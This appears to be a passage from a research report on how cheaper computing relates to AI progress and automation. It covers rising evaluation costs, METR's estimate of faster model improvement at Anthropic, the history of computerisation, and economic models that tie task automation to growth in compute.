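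At the extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Hardware got cheaper during these years, so the amount of computing must have risen faster than the cost. If operations per dollar grow 1.4-fold a year, a 3- to 18-fold annual rise in cost means that each run of the test uses about 4 to 25 times as much computing as a year earlier.

Part of what looks like progress therefore comes from paying more for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues measured the yearly rise in scores twice, first directly and then with the cost of running the test held fixed. Among best-value models on GPQA Diamond, a model scoring 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second, so higher spending was associated with about half the progress, measured in log-odds. The effect was smaller on the other two tests, possibly because developers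 had used reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful answers) to improve models at mathematics and programming without making each answer more expensive. The same comparison on the seven record-holding GPQA models showed no effect of price, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of rising prices from that of time.

Expensive answers can also slow research, because developers generate huge numbers of them when they test a model or train it with reinforcement learning. If each answer costs ten times as much, developers can run fewer trials on the same budget. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier described rising costs at the frontier and falling costs behind it as a problem for anyone trying to evaluate abilities that models are about to gain.

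### Faster progress at Anthropic

Recent evidence suggests that reasoning models, rather than faster growth in computing, have sped up AI's progress. If hardware and budgets drove most of that progress, a faster pace would require computing to grow faster. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight and accelerating curves to four measures of ability and checked which better predicted data left out of the fit. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought it was too early to tell whether Anthropic's latest models had started a further acceleration.

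METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews and examined data on unreleased models, training compute and the use of AI in research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5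 to 2.8.

That interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to tests than its competitors' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

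Unreleased models were important to the result. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest models, was about 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a one-time jump with no change in the pace of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

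METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though compute could still have been growing quickly. Suppose the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute used to grow 14.7-fold a year. Doubling the index's pace would then require effective compute to grow 216-fold a year. If training compute still grows 4.9-fold a year, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 44, and hardware's share of the growth falls from an eighth to a sixteenth. The assumption about the index is crude, and the factor of 44 is inferred rather than measured, but by any similar calculation the extra speed would come from better methods.

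AI itself seems to be responsible for much of the acceleration in AI progress. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October came from using AI in research, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. By that estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, and that its fully autonomous contributions had mattered less so far.

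The staff's estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them little thought. Even if the answers were right, the company as a whole could gain far less because of Amdahl's law. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, research would go only twice as fast.

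Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. His statement is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR did reach some conclusions unwelcome to the company. KSL reported that METR judged Anthropic's public risk report from August to have understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from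 the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

METR also looked for limits that might stop the acceleration, and found no evidence that algorithms, data or computing for training and experiments would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of these limits had changed several times during the review, and it was not confident in the result. A 12-month outlook is also of little use for judging a budget trend that becomes impossible to sustain over five or ten years.

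### Cheap hardware and better algorithms

Even if hardware directly accounts for only an eighth of the growth in effective compute, researchers also need computers to find better algorithms. They test an idea by training models with and without it, and cheaper chips let them run more trials. If AI now does part of the research, that work runs on chips too. An accounting split between hardware, spending and algorithms cannot show how much slower algorithmic progress would have been if chips had stopped improving.

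The reply is right about the mechanism, but the effect on hardware's share is limited because computing for experiments grows with budgets as well as with operations per dollar. Even if all algorithmic progress came from growth in computing, and computing for experiments grew in the same way as computing for training, hardware would account for only 21% of that progress, the same as its share of growth in computing for training. Its share of the growth in effective compute would then rise from an eighth to about a fifth. The share would be much higher only if cheaper chips also caused the growth in budgets, because developers spend more when each dollar buys more. That is probably true to some extent, but no one has measured it, and budgets have grown far faster than chip prices have fallen.

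Moore's law in its original sense accounts for only part of hardware's contribution to AI progress. Even if transistor costs fell by 9% a year, the rate Live in the Future estimated for 2011 to 2022, cheaper transistors would account for under 4% of the present growth in effective compute. The rest of hardware's contribution came from changes such as specialised circuits and calculating with less precise numbers.

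Cheaper hardware matters more over long periods. An Nvidia GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. At the older chip's price-performance, a training run that now costs $1 billion would cost $37 billion, which few developers could afford, even before counting the experiments leading up to it. Decades of cheaper computing made today's training runs affordable, though most of the growth since 2020 has come from larger budgets and better methods.

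## What cheaper computing has automated so far

The price of a calculation fell by a factor of 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006. Computers took over almost all arithmetic, but people still do most paid work, so price alone doesn't determine what gets automated.

Even the automation of arithmetic does not closely match the fall in the price of computing. In the nineteenth century, employers paid a premium for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, dates the end of their trade to around 1900, when offices bought mechanical calculators. That was four decades before computing prices began to fall steeply, so the trillion-fold fall since then played no part in displacing them.

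### Routine tasks

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) is the best-known account of which tasks computers took over. It defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Bookkeeping and monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line are routine in this sense, but driving through city traffic is not, even though most adults find it easier than bookkeeping.

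Their model has one formula for output:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much nonroutine work matters. Computers and routine workers are perfect substitutes, so a firm will not pay a worker more for a unit of routine work than it would pay to have a computer do it. When the price of computers halves, the pay for a unit of routine work halves too. Nonroutine work becomes more valuable, because the people doing it have more routine work to draw on. For example, a lawyer who can search past cases quickly and completely can do better research.

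With β at 0.5, halving the price of computers doubles the pay for nonroutine work and quadruples the amount of routine work done per unit of nonroutine work. Computers do all the extra routine work, because some routine workers move to nonroutine jobs, which now pay relatively better.

To test this, Autor and his colleagues needed data on what people did at work, not just their job titles or education. They combined US census and survey data for 1960 to 1998 with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which government examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. They chose one characteristic to represent each kind of task and scored jobs by where they would have ranked in 1960, which set that year's average at 50.

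| Kind of task | Characteristic used | Change in average score, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine interactive | directing, controlling and planning | +11.5 |
| Nonroutine analytic | mathematical reasoning | +6.8 |
| Routine cognitive | working to set limits and standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | finger dexterity | −4.3 |

Both kinds of routine work were growing in the 1960s, before computers were common. After that, they shrank most in the industries that adopted computers fastest. Those industries had shown no such pattern in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that the decline continued a trend that began before computers arrived. The researchers estimate that the model accounts for 60% of the rise in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of this effect came from changes within occupations. For instance, the government's 1976 job handbook described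 secretaries as typing and taking shorthand, but by 2000 many were training staff and doing research online.

The measures are crude. Finger dexterity, for example, is a poor sign of routine work, since surgeons need it too. When Autor and colleagues replaced the job characteristics they had chosen with broader combinations, the link between computers and a decline in routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the 1990s. In industries with 10 percentage points more routine work in 1960, the share of workers using computers in 1997 was on average about 13 points higher, but routine work explained only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries.

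The changes were also small compared with the fall in price. Nordhaus's growth rates imply that computing became roughly 500,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1998, while the average score for routine cognitive work fell by less than nine points. The comparison is loose because the score doesn't measure the share of work automated, but nobody could have calculated either number from the other.

The 2003 model barely covers nonroutine manual jobs such as cleaning, which computers neither replaced nor made much more productive. Autor's 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, gives these jobs a larger role. It describes how well-paid jobs for highly educated workers and low-paid jobs for less educated workers both grew, while clerical and production jobs in the middle declined. Automation had therefore not started with the least skilled jobs and moved up. In a commentary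 on the paper, the economist Lisa Lynch found its account of employment compelling but its implications for wages less clear, and she offered other explanations for stagnant pay.

### Why price did not decide which tasks went

In the 2003 model, the price of computers determines how much routine work they do, but which tasks count as routine depends on what programmers know how to write down as instructions. Driving a taxi is nonroutine in the model, so computers could not do it even if they were free.

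The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces, ride bicycles and write persuasive letters without being able to state the rules they follow. Autor named this Polanyi's paradox. Programmers could not automate many tasks, however fast their computers were, because they had no procedure to program.

Companies could sometimes automate a job by changing it to suit a machine. A machine can fit a windscreen on an assembly line because every car arrives in the same position, while a repair shop would need a machine that could adapt to each car. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work without being able to check a signature or make conversation. In such cases, the cost of automation depended on the cost of redesigning the factory or bank as well as on the price of computing.

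Moravec's paradox is that arithmetic and chess, which people find hard, are comparatively easy for machines, while seeing and moving, which small children manage, are hard for machines. Moravec attributed this to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement but very little time to refine abstract thought. People are so good at seeing that they don't notice the effort it takes.

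Nordhaus estimates that a person with a pencil does about one addition every seven seconds, while Moravec estimates that the retina does the equivalent of a billion instructions a second. On these rough figures, matching the retina takes about 7 billion times as much computing as matching the person's arithmetic. That is 33 doublings, or about 50 years if performance per dollar doubles every 18 months. The price of computing therefore partly explains Moravec's paradox, but a forecaster would need to estimate the computing required for each task separately rather than use one figure for the whole brain.

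Learning from data has greatly weakened Polanyi's paradox, because a model can pick up from examples a skill that nobody can put into rules. In 2003 Autor and his colleagues gave city driving and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of nonroutine tasks. In a footnote, they described neural networks as a technology under development that had played little part in the computer revolution. Software now reads handwriting routinely, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several US cities. Autor and his colleagues also wrote that very few computer systems could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments, but language models now do both.

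Some of the paradox remains, because a model still needs examples or a way to tell a good result from a bad one. If a firm's best negotiator can't explain what she does and nobody has recorded her doing it, the model has little to learn from.

Moravec's paradox has held up for movement but not for perception. Machines now recognise speech and images cheaply, but robots that can do the varied work of a plumber or a cleaner are not in ordinary use in 2026. One likely reason is that developers can train a language model on an enormous stock of existing text and code, but have no comparable record of what hands do and feel. Practice on real robots is slow and breaks things. Cheaper chips help with simulated practice, but its usefulness depends on how closely the simulation matches the real world.

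In the 2003 model, computers complement analytic and interactive work. But AI is now learning that work fastest, while much of the manual work set aside in the model is still hard to automate. A forecast that assumed the earlier pattern would continue as computing got cheaper would have been wrong about the order in which tasks were automated.

### The productivity record

When machines replace labour, each remaining hour of work should produce more. For a long time, productivity statistics showed little of this increase. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in those statistics.

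The economic gains from computing arrived in the late 1990s. The Irrelevant Investor's *The End of Moore's Law* (2020) reports a study by US government economists, who found that the economy grew about 4.3% a year in the second half of the decade. Computing contributed more than 1.4 percentage points, or about a third of that growth. The figure includes greater efficiency in making computers as well as investment in using them, so only part of it reflects work done by computers in other industries.

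The boom did not last. Output per hour in US business grew only 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Nordhaus found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, grew fastest in the 1950s, before most firms had a computer, and by only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014.

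A large fall in the price of computing can have a modest effect on output because an input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of costs multiplied by its own growth. If computing makes up 2% of a firm's costs and the firm uses 40% more of it each year, this adds about 0.8% a year to output. For computing to contribute much more, it has to take a larger share of costs, which happens only if firms find new work for it. The market research firm IDC estimated in 2002 that companies spent about 4% of their revenue on information technology of every kind.

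Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found in 2003 that firms' investments in computers paid off well, but with a delay of about five years while managers learned to use them. Brynjolfsson now sees the same pattern in AI. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that US productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and his view that the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it.

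Official productivity figures since then are good but not startling. Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, so it picked up before most firms had generative AI.

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives a reason to doubt that AI explains much of the 2025 figure. Generative AI was involved in 4.1% of US working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025. If it made those hours 30% more productive, the increase in use would have added about half a percentage point to productivity, a respectable contribution from one technology but well short of the gap between 2.7% and the old average. However, these figures are more than a year old and mostly describe people using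 AI for small, separate tasks, not agents working alone for hours.

### When processor speeds stalled

National statistics can't separate the effect of computing from everything else that happened in the same years. Neil Thompson used the stall in clock speeds described earlier as something closer to an experiment. In 2002 Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz, but in 2004 it gave up on reaching 4, and in 2005 it began selling chips with two cores instead. Until then, a firm's existing programs ran faster whenever it bought new computers. After the change, only programs that could divide their work between cores did.

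*Moore's Law goes Multicore*, an early draft of Thompson's study, compares Swedish firms whose software could use several cores with firms whose software could not. A market research company had recorded the software in use at 6,600 Swedish workplaces from 2001 to 2007. Thompson asked about 300 computer scientists how well each type of software ran in parallel, and about a fifth replied. He averaged the ratings for each workplace's software, then compared the change in the firms' total factor productivity before and after the switch to multicore processors.

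Before 2005, firms with more parallel software and firms with less had similar productivity and similar growth. By 2007, productivity was growing 0.75 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation of additional parallelism. Over the whole period, the third of firms with the most parallel software gained 2.5 percentage points in productivity relative to the third with the least, all of it after the switch. To check whether older industry trends explained the gain, Thompson repeated the analysis as if the switch had happened in 2002, and the result suggested that they did not.

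Intel's change of plan surprised nearly everyone, so firms can hardly have chosen their software because they expected it. This makes the study better evidence of cause and effect than the usual finding that productive firms own more computers. Its measurements are weaker, because Thompson did not know how heavily each firm used each program, and missing accounts left only about 35% of the sample for the full analysis. The gap is also surprisingly large for firms whose software was typically rated only "somewhat" or "moderately" parallel. A later version, *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), reaches the same broad conclusion, that firms with unsuitable software benefited much less from later chips.

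Firms could rewrite their software, but doing so was expensive. The film studio DreamWorks rewrote large parts of its animation code and improved its performance by 70%. Even good rewrites had limits. With eight cores, the statistics program Stata ran one common type of calculation 6.5 times faster but another only 1.2 times faster. These firms could buy the same chips at the same prices, but they got very different amounts of useful computing from them.

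### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus examined past automation through a set of tests for whether computing was about to transform the economy. He defines a "singularity" as growth that keeps accelerating, and sets the threshold at 20% a year.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between inputs when relative prices change. If the elasticity between computing and labour is above one, cheaper computing takes a growing share of spending, and growth speeds up as the economy relies more on the input that improves fastest. If it is below one, that share shrinks, and growth is eventually limited by the work that computers can't do. In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25 and let capital improve by 10% a year with a constant workforce. Growth stayed unremarkable for about 70 years, then rose sharply. Wages also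 rose very fast, even as workers' share of income fell towards zero.

He proposed six signs that such a process had begun. In the 2017 version of the paper, the US data met two of them.

| Sign | Result in 2017 | On current data |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | No timely estimate |
| Productivity growth rising | Not met | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Met, but singularity about 100 years away | Stronger |
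| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Not met | Economists dispute the test |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Met, but singularity over 100 years away | Stronger |
| Hidden productivity gains showing up outside IT | Not met | No regular estimate |

When Nordhaus published the paper in 2021, he still concluded that the singularity was not near. The last column draws mainly on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows three of his signs and several others. As of July 2026, it rated the evidence from productivity as neutral, from capital's share as strong, and from information capital as mild to strong. Its researchers dropped the test of capital relative to output because they think a transformed economy would eventually get more output from each unit of capital, so the ratio should fall. Overall, they saw no decisive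 evidence of a transformation.

The lab rates evidence as "strong" by comparing each indicator with its trend level in 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually count as strong evidence without having sped up. Capital's share of output is an example. Labour's share of output in US business fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Nordhaus counted everything except pay as capital's share, which makes it 47%. At the 0.47 points a year he used, it would reach his 80% danger level around 2096, close to his original estimate of 2100.

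A straight line is poorly suited to forecasting a process that is supposed to accelerate. If the elasticity σ is constant, the ratio of capital's share to labour's rises with effective capital per worker (the quantity of capital multiplied by its quality) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. For capital's share to rise from 47% to 80%, that ratio must increase 4.5-fold. This requires effective capital per worker to grow about 1,900-fold if σ is 1.25, which takes 79 years at 10% a year, but only 20-fold if σ is 2, which takes 32 years. Nordhaus could not reliably tell from the data whether the actual elasticity differs from one, the value at which capital's share does not rise.

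The tests are also designed in a way that detects automation only after firms have adopted it widely enough to affect national accounts, so nobody could have used them in 2017 to predict what AI models would be able to do in 2026. They are much better for showing when people have wrongly assumed that a spectacular improvement in one sector must already be transforming the rest.

### Whether the link could become more regular

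The record so far suggests that the price of computing limits what machines can do cheaply, but that other factors determine when they do it. A forecaster in 1970 who knew exactly how the price of computing would change over the next 50 years could not have predicted from it that bookkeeping would be automated before taxi driving, that productivity would surge in 1995 and fade a decade later, or that some firms would gain from the chips of 2005 and others would not.

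A more hopeful interpretation for forecasters is that the link between cheaper computing and automation was irregular because each task needed its own program. Thompson and colleagues found fairly steady gains in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, where people had a method that could use more computing. A language model applies one method to thousands of tasks, so a larger training run can improve bookkeeping, legal drafting and programming at the same time. An AI company can also adapt its model to a new chip once and pass the gain on to all its customers, whereas after 2005 every firm with software unsuited to the new hardware had to rewrite it.

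This is a good argument about Polanyi's paradox, the main obstacle in the 2003 model. It is weaker on the other obstacles, because a general model doesn't shorten the years that managers spend reorganising their firms and hasn't yet made robots as dexterous as plumbers. A more regular link between computing and automation is therefore most plausible for work that people already do on computers and whose results someone can check.

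## Economic models that tie automation to computing

Some economists assume a regular link between computing and automation. They rank every task by the computing a machine needs to do it, let the available computing grow exponentially, and calculate how output and wages respond as machines take on tasks higher in the ranking. These models make the extrapolation from Moore's law exact, so it is easier to see which assumptions produce the forecast dates.

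### An automation frontier that follows Moore's law

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can do. They break work into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than the ones in occupational databases. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and grading problem sets. They argue that new jobs only recombine these small tasks, so the list of tasks never changes. Writing prompts for AI models was a new job, but it combined things people had always done: defining goals, writing requests and judging the results.

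Each task has a complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to interpret as the number of FLOP a machine needs to do it. The automation frontier, I, is the most complex task that machines can do, and it grows at a constant rate g:

I(t) = I(0) × e^(gt)

They justify the exponential with Moore's law and the growth of training compute. But they put the doubling time at about two years for chips and six months for training compute, and the choice between them changes every resulting date.

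Firms can use capital or labour for tasks below the frontier, but only labour for tasks above it. Output depends on the amount y that the economy does of each task:

output = A × [average over all tasks of y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

A is overall productivity, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and Suh generally set σ below one, so more of one task cannot make up for a lack of another. At σ = 0.5, their usual value, the formula reduces to A times the harmonic mean of the task quantities. If the economy starts with one unit of every task and machines then raise half the tasks to 100 units, output rises only from 1 to 1.98. An infinite amount of those tasks would raise it only to 2.

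In the model, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. While capital is plentiful and people are scarce, each newly automated task frees workers for the tasks that only they can do, and the economy produces more. Eventually so few of those tasks remain that labour is no longer scarce. This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, each measured by the work it can do. With ten times as much capital as labour, the threshold is 91%. In an example with σ = 0.2, total wages rise until machines do slightly over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. After that, an hour of work earns only as much as the capital that could replace it.

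More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether automation outpaces investment. That in turn depends on how much of the remaining work is very complex.

### How the distribution of tasks sets the date

In one version of the model, task complexity has no upper limit. The share of tasks that need more than i operations follows a power law, i^(−λ). If the frontier grows at rate g, the unautomated share shrinks at rate λ × g and never reaches zero.

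If λ is 0.1, each tenfold increase in computing automates about a fifth of the remaining tasks. If computing also doubles every two years, g is 0.347, and the unautomated share falls by about 3.4% a year. The table compares this with two faster rates from earlier in the report: the fivefold yearly growth of training compute and the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given test score. The last column uses Korinek and Suh's formulas and their values for saving, depreciation and productivity.

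| Growth of the frontier | Yearly fall in unautomated share | Time for that share to halve | Long-run wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× every two years | 3.4% | 20 years | rise about 7% a year |
| 5× a year | 15% | 4.3 years | rise about 4% a year |
| 13× a year | 23% | 2.7 years | fall to the return on capital |

Wages grow more slowly in the second row than in the first because investment can't keep up with automation. In the third row, investment falls so far behind that wages collapse, although some tasks always remain for people. Nobody has measured λ. Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario assumes that the unautomated share shrinks by 1% a year, which gives output growth of about 2%, close to what rich countries have experienced over the past century.

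In the other version, complexity has a maximum, on the reasoning that the human brain has finite computing power. Machines then reach the last task on a definite date, and wages collapse however much people save. If the hardest tasks need a million times as much computing as machines now have (six orders of magnitude), the last one falls after

6 / log₁₀(growth per year)

years. A two-year doubling adds 0.15 orders of magnitude a year and takes about 40 years. A 13-fold yearly gain adds 1.11 and takes about 5.4.

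The two versions are hard to tell apart in early data, so a forecaster could observe automation for two decades without knowing whether it would ever finish. If computing doubles every two years and the bounded version spreads the remaining tasks evenly over the six orders of magnitude, then after ten years 71% of those tasks are still unautomated with the power law and 75% with the bounded distribution. After 20 years the figure is 50% in both. After 40 years it is 25% with the power law and zero with the bounded distribution.

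Korinek and Suh took their two timelines for full automation, 20 years and 5 years, from Geoffrey Hinton rather than deriving them from data on computing. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Korinek and Suh then set the maximum complexity so that the frontier would reach it in 20 years or in 5. The simulations show what would happen to wages if Hinton were right. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. In the 5-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. Output eventually grows 18% a year.

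Korinek and Suh also consider a mixed scenario in which AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but a long tail remains. Wages collapse at first and start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has made labour scarce again. A fixed resource such as land or minerals makes the outlook for wages worse. If its owners receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. But if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything.

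### From effective compute to a share of tasks

Two models are meant to place the frontier on an actual scale of computing. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* adapts Cotra's biological anchors framework. In the model, AI abilities improve continuously with training compute and better algorithms, and the share of work that AI can do is tracked on the way to full automation. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his best-known result, that AI would need only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the inputs.

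That three-year transition requires computing to grow much faster than chips improve. If effective compute grows 14.7-fold a year, it increases by 3.5 orders of magnitude in three years. At one doubling every two years, the same increase would take 23 years.

Epoch AI later built a fuller economic model, *GATE* (2025), in which automation raises output and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. The share of tasks that AI can do follows a simple rule. It stays at its starting level, 10%, until effective compute reaches a lower threshold. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute, and reaches 100% at an upper threshold T. Between the thresholds,

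share = 10% + 90% × (orders of magnitude above the lower threshold) / (orders of magnitude between the two)

Epoch AI takes T from Cotra's biological anchors, with a default of 10^36.5 operations and a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Davidson's median was similar, at 10^36. The lower threshold is 10^30.5, so the thresholds are six orders of magnitude apart by default, as in the bounded example above.

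*GATE* starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The table shows how many years pass before full automation for different values of T if effective compute grows at a constant rate, although in the full model growth depends on investment. The middle rate would result if training budgets stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at their present pace.

| Growth of effective compute | T = 10³³ | T = 10^36.5 | T = 10⁴¹ |
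|---|---|---|---|
| 2× every two years | 49 years | 72 years | 102 years |
| 4.2× a year | 12 years | 17 years | 25 years |
| 14.7× a year | 6 years | 9 years | 13 years |

The wait depends more on the growth rate than on the threshold, T. Raising T across its whole range, a factor of 100 million, roughly doubles the wait, while going from the fastest growth rate to the slowest multiplies it by almost eight. This agrees with the review of Cotra's forecast, which found that the forecast's main error was in the growth of effective compute.

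The lower threshold has the weakest support, and Epoch AI says it has only "weak evidence" for the distance between the lower and upper thresholds. It noted that several studies expected substantial automation within a decade, assumed that computing would grow by five orders of magnitude in that time, and put the start of automation at that level. The threshold is therefore partly a forecast of dates converted into a number of operations, much like the maximum complexity that Korinek and Suh took from Hinton. The conversion is also out of date, because growth of 14.7-fold a year adds nearly 12 orders of magnitude in a decade, which would put the start of automation beyond the default point for its completion.

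Epoch AI defends the general approach by citing a forecast by Moravec. In 1976 he estimated that the part of the brain that handles sight had 1.6 million times the processing power of computer vision systems. At one doubling every two years, closing the gap would take about 40 years, which gives a date of 2016. Epoch AI calls this remarkably accurate. The forecast is a success for the method, but it covers only one ability, and Epoch AI chose it after seeing how it turned out.

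AI that can do a task still needs computing to run. *GATE* assumes that replacing one worker takes 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest tasks, based on reading printed characters, and 10²⁴ for the hardest, based on an estimate for the brain. The model starts with about 10²⁸ operations a year for running AI, enough for 10 trillion "digital workers" on the easiest tasks but only 10,000 on the hardest, compared with 3.6 billion human workers.

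Hardware prices also limit the largest training runs. *GATE*'s default settings let algorithms become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, so reaching T takes at least 10^32.5 physical operations. At the model's starting price, chips that could perform that many operations in a year would cost about $300 trillion, nearly three times the world's annual output. Performance per dollar would have to rise about 300-fold to bring that cost down to $1 trillion, which would take 14 years at 49% a year. Cheaper hardware becomes essential once algorithms and budgets reach their limits, although it contributes little to the growth of effective compute now.

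### When physical tasks need more computing

Both models put physical tasks, such as cleaning a hotel room, on the same scale as cognitive tasks, such as drafting a contract. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) separates the two. It starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any work with enough computing, wages approach the cost of the computing that would replace a worker, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Bara gives physical tasks a much higher computing requirement, arguing that a robot has to process images, simulate physics and control its movements in real time.

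In his numerical example, an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ operations and an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. Computing grows 22% a year, and each kind of work receives half of all income. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. In between, labour keeps about half of all income.

Those two dates come from an error in units. Bara sets the world's starting supply of computing at 10²² operations a year, but his introduction and *GATE* both give roughly that number as operations per second. A year has about 30 million seconds, so his starting supply is too low by about that factor. If this is corrected and nothing else changes, the world already has enough computing for the cognitive work in his example and would have enough for the physical work in about six years instead of 92.

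The delay between automating the two kinds of work is more robust, because it depends only on the growth rate of computing and the ratio of their computing requirements. If the ratio is 10 million, the delay is about 80 years at Bara's growth rate, 47 years at one doubling every two years, and 6.3 years at a 13-fold yearly gain. If computing is the constraint on robots, it could protect manual jobs for a working lifetime or for less than a decade.

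Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing can automate. Labour then keeps a fixed share of income forever, because he sets the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work at exactly one. With an elasticity below one, as in the other models, people doing the essential physical work would receive a growing share of income as cognitive work became abundant.

### Weak links

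When the elasticity is low, the last tasks to be automated matter a great deal. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links, because plenty of everything else cannot make up for a shortage of one of them. They use the idea to explain past growth and then to project the effects of AI, and they describe their numbers as preliminary.

In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes the cheaper way to do it. At that moment, the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would. This gives a formula for the growth of total factor productivity:

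productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (yearly improvement of machines − yearly improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at the tasks they still do and all other sources of progress. Jones and Tonetti estimate it by starting with the growth of labour-augmenting productivity, which was 2.3% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023. Part of that growth came from automation, which left the same workers with fewer tasks to cover. Machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Dividing that rate by 1 − σ, with σ at 0.3, shows that automation added at least 2.4 percentage points a year. Subtracting this from 2.3% leaves a baseline of at most about −0.1%. Productivity grew 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income, so machines must have improved at individual tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.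 The gap was also at least 3 points in all five industries they examined, and at least 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving at the same pace.

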